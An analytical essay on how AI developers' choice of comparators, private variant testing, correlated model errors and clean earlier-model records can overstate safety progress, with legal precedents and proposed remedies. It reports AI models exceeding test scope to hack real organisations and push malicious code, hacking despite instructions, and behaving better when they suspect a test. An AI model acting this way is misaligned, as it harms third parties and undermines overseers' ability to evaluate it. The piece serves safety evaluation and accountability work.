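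Anthropic's Mythos 5 is an easy model to improve on. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skills, the model exceeded the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model they tested. If models' behaviour varies partly by chance, the successor to an unusually bad model will probably look better even if the developer has learned nothing.

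Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often recognise that they are in a test. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. If it behaves well partly because of that suspicion, its 3.1 per cent is not fully comparable with the 39 per cent for Mythos 5, even though both figures come from the same scenarios.

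Anthropic did publish both comparators, and its system cards also include unfavourable comparisons. In its June 2026 *System Card*, it rated the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. In a later card, it described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. All of these comparisons are with Anthropic's own models, so they can't show whether a rival's model would have done better.

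The choice of comparator doesn't always matter much. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on computer-use tasks when the prompt included an instruction not to hack. The rate was 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 31.6 for Opus 4.6 and 20.6 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate was therefore 88 per cent lower than Opus 4.6's and 82 per cent lower than Sonnet 4.6's. Readers can check whether a claim of progress depends on the comparator by repeating the calculation with each plausible one.

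### Choosing which version to submit

Developers can also choose which version of their own model enters a comparison. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

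where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. A lead of 17 points means that A should win about 52 per cent of votes. The site measures what people prefer, not harm, but the same problem could arise on any safety leaderboard that let developers choose among versions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test many variants of a model in private and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

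This practice inflates scores because each measured score is a model's true score plus some error. For N variants with measured scores ŝ₁ to ŝ_N and the same true score s,

E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N)] > s

whenever N is at least 2. If every score has a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

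The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. They also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8 per cent of the leaderboard, putting the share at 40.9 per cent. This second dispute is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9 per cent of the site's data to fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent to models with open weights, which together come close to the operators' figure. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

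The operators also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't simply report their highest test result. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this misses the main point, because a company can use the private scores to decide which model to release. In one case, the public could not use the model that earned the score. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The operators then added the version that people could download.

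Arena still lets companies test several variants under its April 2026 rules, but it marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on that variant after its release. These new votes remove the part of the winner's advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from picking the variant that best suits Arena's voters. That variant may be no better for anyone else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

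The same selection would make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose a developer trains 27 versions of a chatbot, each of which gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of prompts, and tests each on 500 prompts. The best version will typically score about 3 per cent. The developer could truthfully publish that figure as a test result, but users would still get harmful answers to 5 per cent of prompts.

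### Peers that fail alike

If a company's model does as much harm as its competitors' models, the company can describe it as ordinary. This comparison is less reassuring because the developers do not work independently. They train on much of the same web text, hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's published methods. Some also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation.

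Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar.

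Both studies mainly concern questions with known answers, so they don't show that different chatbots encourage delusions or help criminals in the same situations. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and independent students would agree on those too. But there is direct evidence that one model can pass a behavioural trait to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, although the data never mentioned owls. Misaligned behaviour also transferred, but the effect depended on both models starting from the same or a very similar base model.

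Correlation reduces how much a group of peers can reveal. If n systems' results each have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. With ten systems and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.6. An assessor who lists ten competitors as the comparison class may therefore have little more than one independent case.

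Suppose that every company trains its chatbot on ratings from users, who tend to reward flattery, and that every chatbot then reinforces the delusions of 1 per cent of vulnerable users. Comparing one of these chatbots with equally capable ones would show no excess harm, because the others cause the same harm. Comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots could reveal the harm, because the non-users did not receive the flattery.

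Shared errors can also affect grading in benchmarks that use language models as judges, as AILuminate does. Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges favoured models similar to themselves, so a judge could miss a dangerous answer that similar models also failed to recognise.

### Baselines that outsiders can't rebuild

To check a claim that a new model is safer than an old one, an outsider needs the old model, the test and the scoring rule. Developers control access to the old model, and often to the test and scoring rule as well. Once a company stops offering a model, researchers cannot run new tests on it, so any comparison has to rely on results recorded earlier.

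Leaderboards also lose models because operators remove them. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly reduced 205 of the 243 public models to almost no contests, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64 per cent had open weights or were fully open-source. The Bradley–Terry model can rank two systems that have never competed directly if a chain of shared opponents connects them. These indirect comparisons become less reliable if old models no longer compete against new ones and visitors' prompts change over the years.

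Some models are never available to outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's most capable system in July 2026 was an internal one called Model 2. If a developer compares a new product with such a model, nobody else can repeat the comparison without the developer's permission. Companies' terms of service can also discourage tests of public models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues warned that researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

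### A clean record from earlier models

The comparison class a developer controls most is its own earlier models. European rules already let providers use these as reference models, and Anthropic uses its own as evidence about dangers that no test has revealed. Claim 3.1 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that experience with prior Anthropic models "suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely" in the new ones. A model is misaligned, roughly, if its internal reasoning pursues something unethical or contrary to its developer's intentions. The misalignment is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of situations, and severe if it could contribute to a catastrophe.

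Anthropic reasons that it trained the earlier models in similar ways and noticed no misalignment of this kind in them, though it probably would have if there had been any. The claim is one of four that support a broader conclusion. The other three concern experiments in which Anthropic deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, the particular training of the new models, and tests of their behaviour.

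A clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that a developer's method of training produces a hidden fault in a share θ of models, that tests detect the fault with probability d, and that n earlier models have passed. The highest value of θ that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the solution of

(1 − dθ)ⁿ = 0.05

With ten independent models and perfect tests, θ could still be as high as 26 per cent, or 52 per cent if the tests detect only half of faults. Models that share data and methods are not independent, and with only one independent case the limit is 95 per cent, even with perfect tests.

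Anthropic could reply that similarity helps its argument, because whatever was true of the old models is probably true of new ones that are nearly the same. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends almost entirely on whether anyone would have noticed a fault in the old models.

Recent incidents give some reason for doubt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. One case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The blogger thezvi points out that Claude could have reached the internet in about 141,000 test runs without Anthropic noticing, and asks whether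 the company would notice something worse. Rare incidents are harder to spot than misalignment that appears almost everywhere, so the delay doesn't refute Claim 3.1. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A model can also behave worse than its predecessors. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes Anthropic's conclusion in April that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. AISI and Anthropic found a later model in the same line, Mythos 5, to be the most aggressive. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

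In October, METR reviewed this part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

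If earlier models were harmless mainly because they were weak, their record is little evidence that a stronger model will be harmless. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

An earlier report by Anthropic (2025) usefully restricted such arguments. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4 could also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks if they met stated conditions. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

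### When the whole industry is careless

Courts faced the problem of a lax comparison class long before AI. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. If they had, their masters would have heard the storm warnings and could have sought shelter. Most tug owners did not provide radios.

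In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not supplying their tugs with radios. The trial judge had reached the same result by finding that tugs customarily carried them. Judge Learned Hand found no such custom, since only one company supplied radios to its tugs, but thought the owners should have supplied them anyway. He wrote that what most people in a trade do is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must ultimately decide what care is due.

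Hand later gave a rule of thumb for that decision, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs an AI company $2 million a year and removes a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected saving is $5 million, so the company should install the filter even if no rival has one. The rule still uses a counterfactual comparison, but with the same company taking more care, not with other companies.

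Industry custom remains useful evidence. A company that takes less care than all its competitors will find it hard to explain why, and one that lowers its mitigations to match a careless rival can't rely on the rival's conduct as a complete defence. Courts can also use custom to judge which precautions are practical. In *The T.J. Hooper*, radios were cheap and at least one company already used them. A court may struggle to identify a precaution that no AI developer has tried.

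Judges usually hold doctors to the standard of what competent members of their profession do. A well-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which two ophthalmologists had not tested a young patient for glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still found the ophthalmologists liable, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Other courts have rarely followed the decision. If American courts came to treat AI developers more like doctors than like tug owners, following their peers' practice would be a much stronger defence.

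### Remedies and their costs

Naming the comparators before testing begins would stop a developer from picking the most flattering one afterwards. A company could promise to report the previous model in the same line, its safest current model and the strongest rival it can test. It could add others later but not drop any. Medicine offers some evidence that advance commitments work. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government, and found that 17 of 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. Naming comparators early takes little effort, but it can't improve a bad test, and a list written a year earlier may omit an important new rival.

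Singh and colleagues propose the equivalent for leaderboards, which is to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. This would let readers correct for selection. It might also discourage companies from testing unfinished models in public, since every low score would stay on the record.

A frozen historical baseline prevents many small increases in risk from disappearing into a moving average. But tests change too, so keeping the old number is not enough. In autumn 2026 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new way of scoring how reliably models use a command line. Many models' positions shifted, and the operators had to recompute past scores, which they could do only because they had kept the underlying records. Whoever maintains a frozen baseline needs to keep the prompts, answers and scoring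 code. When the scoring rule changes, they also need to run the old and new rules together for a while to see how much of any change in scores comes from the rule.

Preserving the old models is better still, because researchers can then run tests nobody had thought of when the models were new. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Outsiders also need access to the models, along with the filters and instructions the company used at the time. Storage is cheap, but running old models takes staff and computing power. Reopening an unsafe model to the public just to preserve a baseline would be unwise, but companies could offer access only to approved researchers.

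Testing across companies removes each developer's control over the method. For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a project that included Anthropic staff and a researcher from AISI, tested frontier models acting as agents for sabotage and other failures. Such studies can supply the rivals' figures that system cards lack. But if all the models share a fault, a cross-company average will still make it look normal. The companies with the most to hide can also stay out of a voluntary study. Governments could require more. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes how California's frontier AI law requires companies to disclose evidence about their risk management and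 lets government bodies verify it.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can see comparisons that it would otherwise make in private. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

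Early results show both the value and the limits of such access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had read only the public report could hardly have reached that judgement with confidence. But in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and roughly what they covered, so readers know what they have to take on trust. Anthropic compares the evaluators to resident bank examiners,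 but METR works under an agreement with the company it is assessing and lacks the examiners' legal powers.

Deciding how much harm is too much requires an absolute limit, which none of these measures provides. If Anthropic had set a limit of 1 per cent in the sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 would have failed it at 3.1 per cent, whether the comparator was Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5. Someone has to justify the number, and a low limit takes many scenarios to test. A tester needs about 3,000 scenarios without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that a rate is below 0.1 per cent, and the scenarios may not resemble real use. A relative limit is still worth keeping alongside the absolute one. Under a 1 per cent limit alone, a developer whose model fails in 0.2 per cent of scenarios could let the next one fail in 0.9 per cent.
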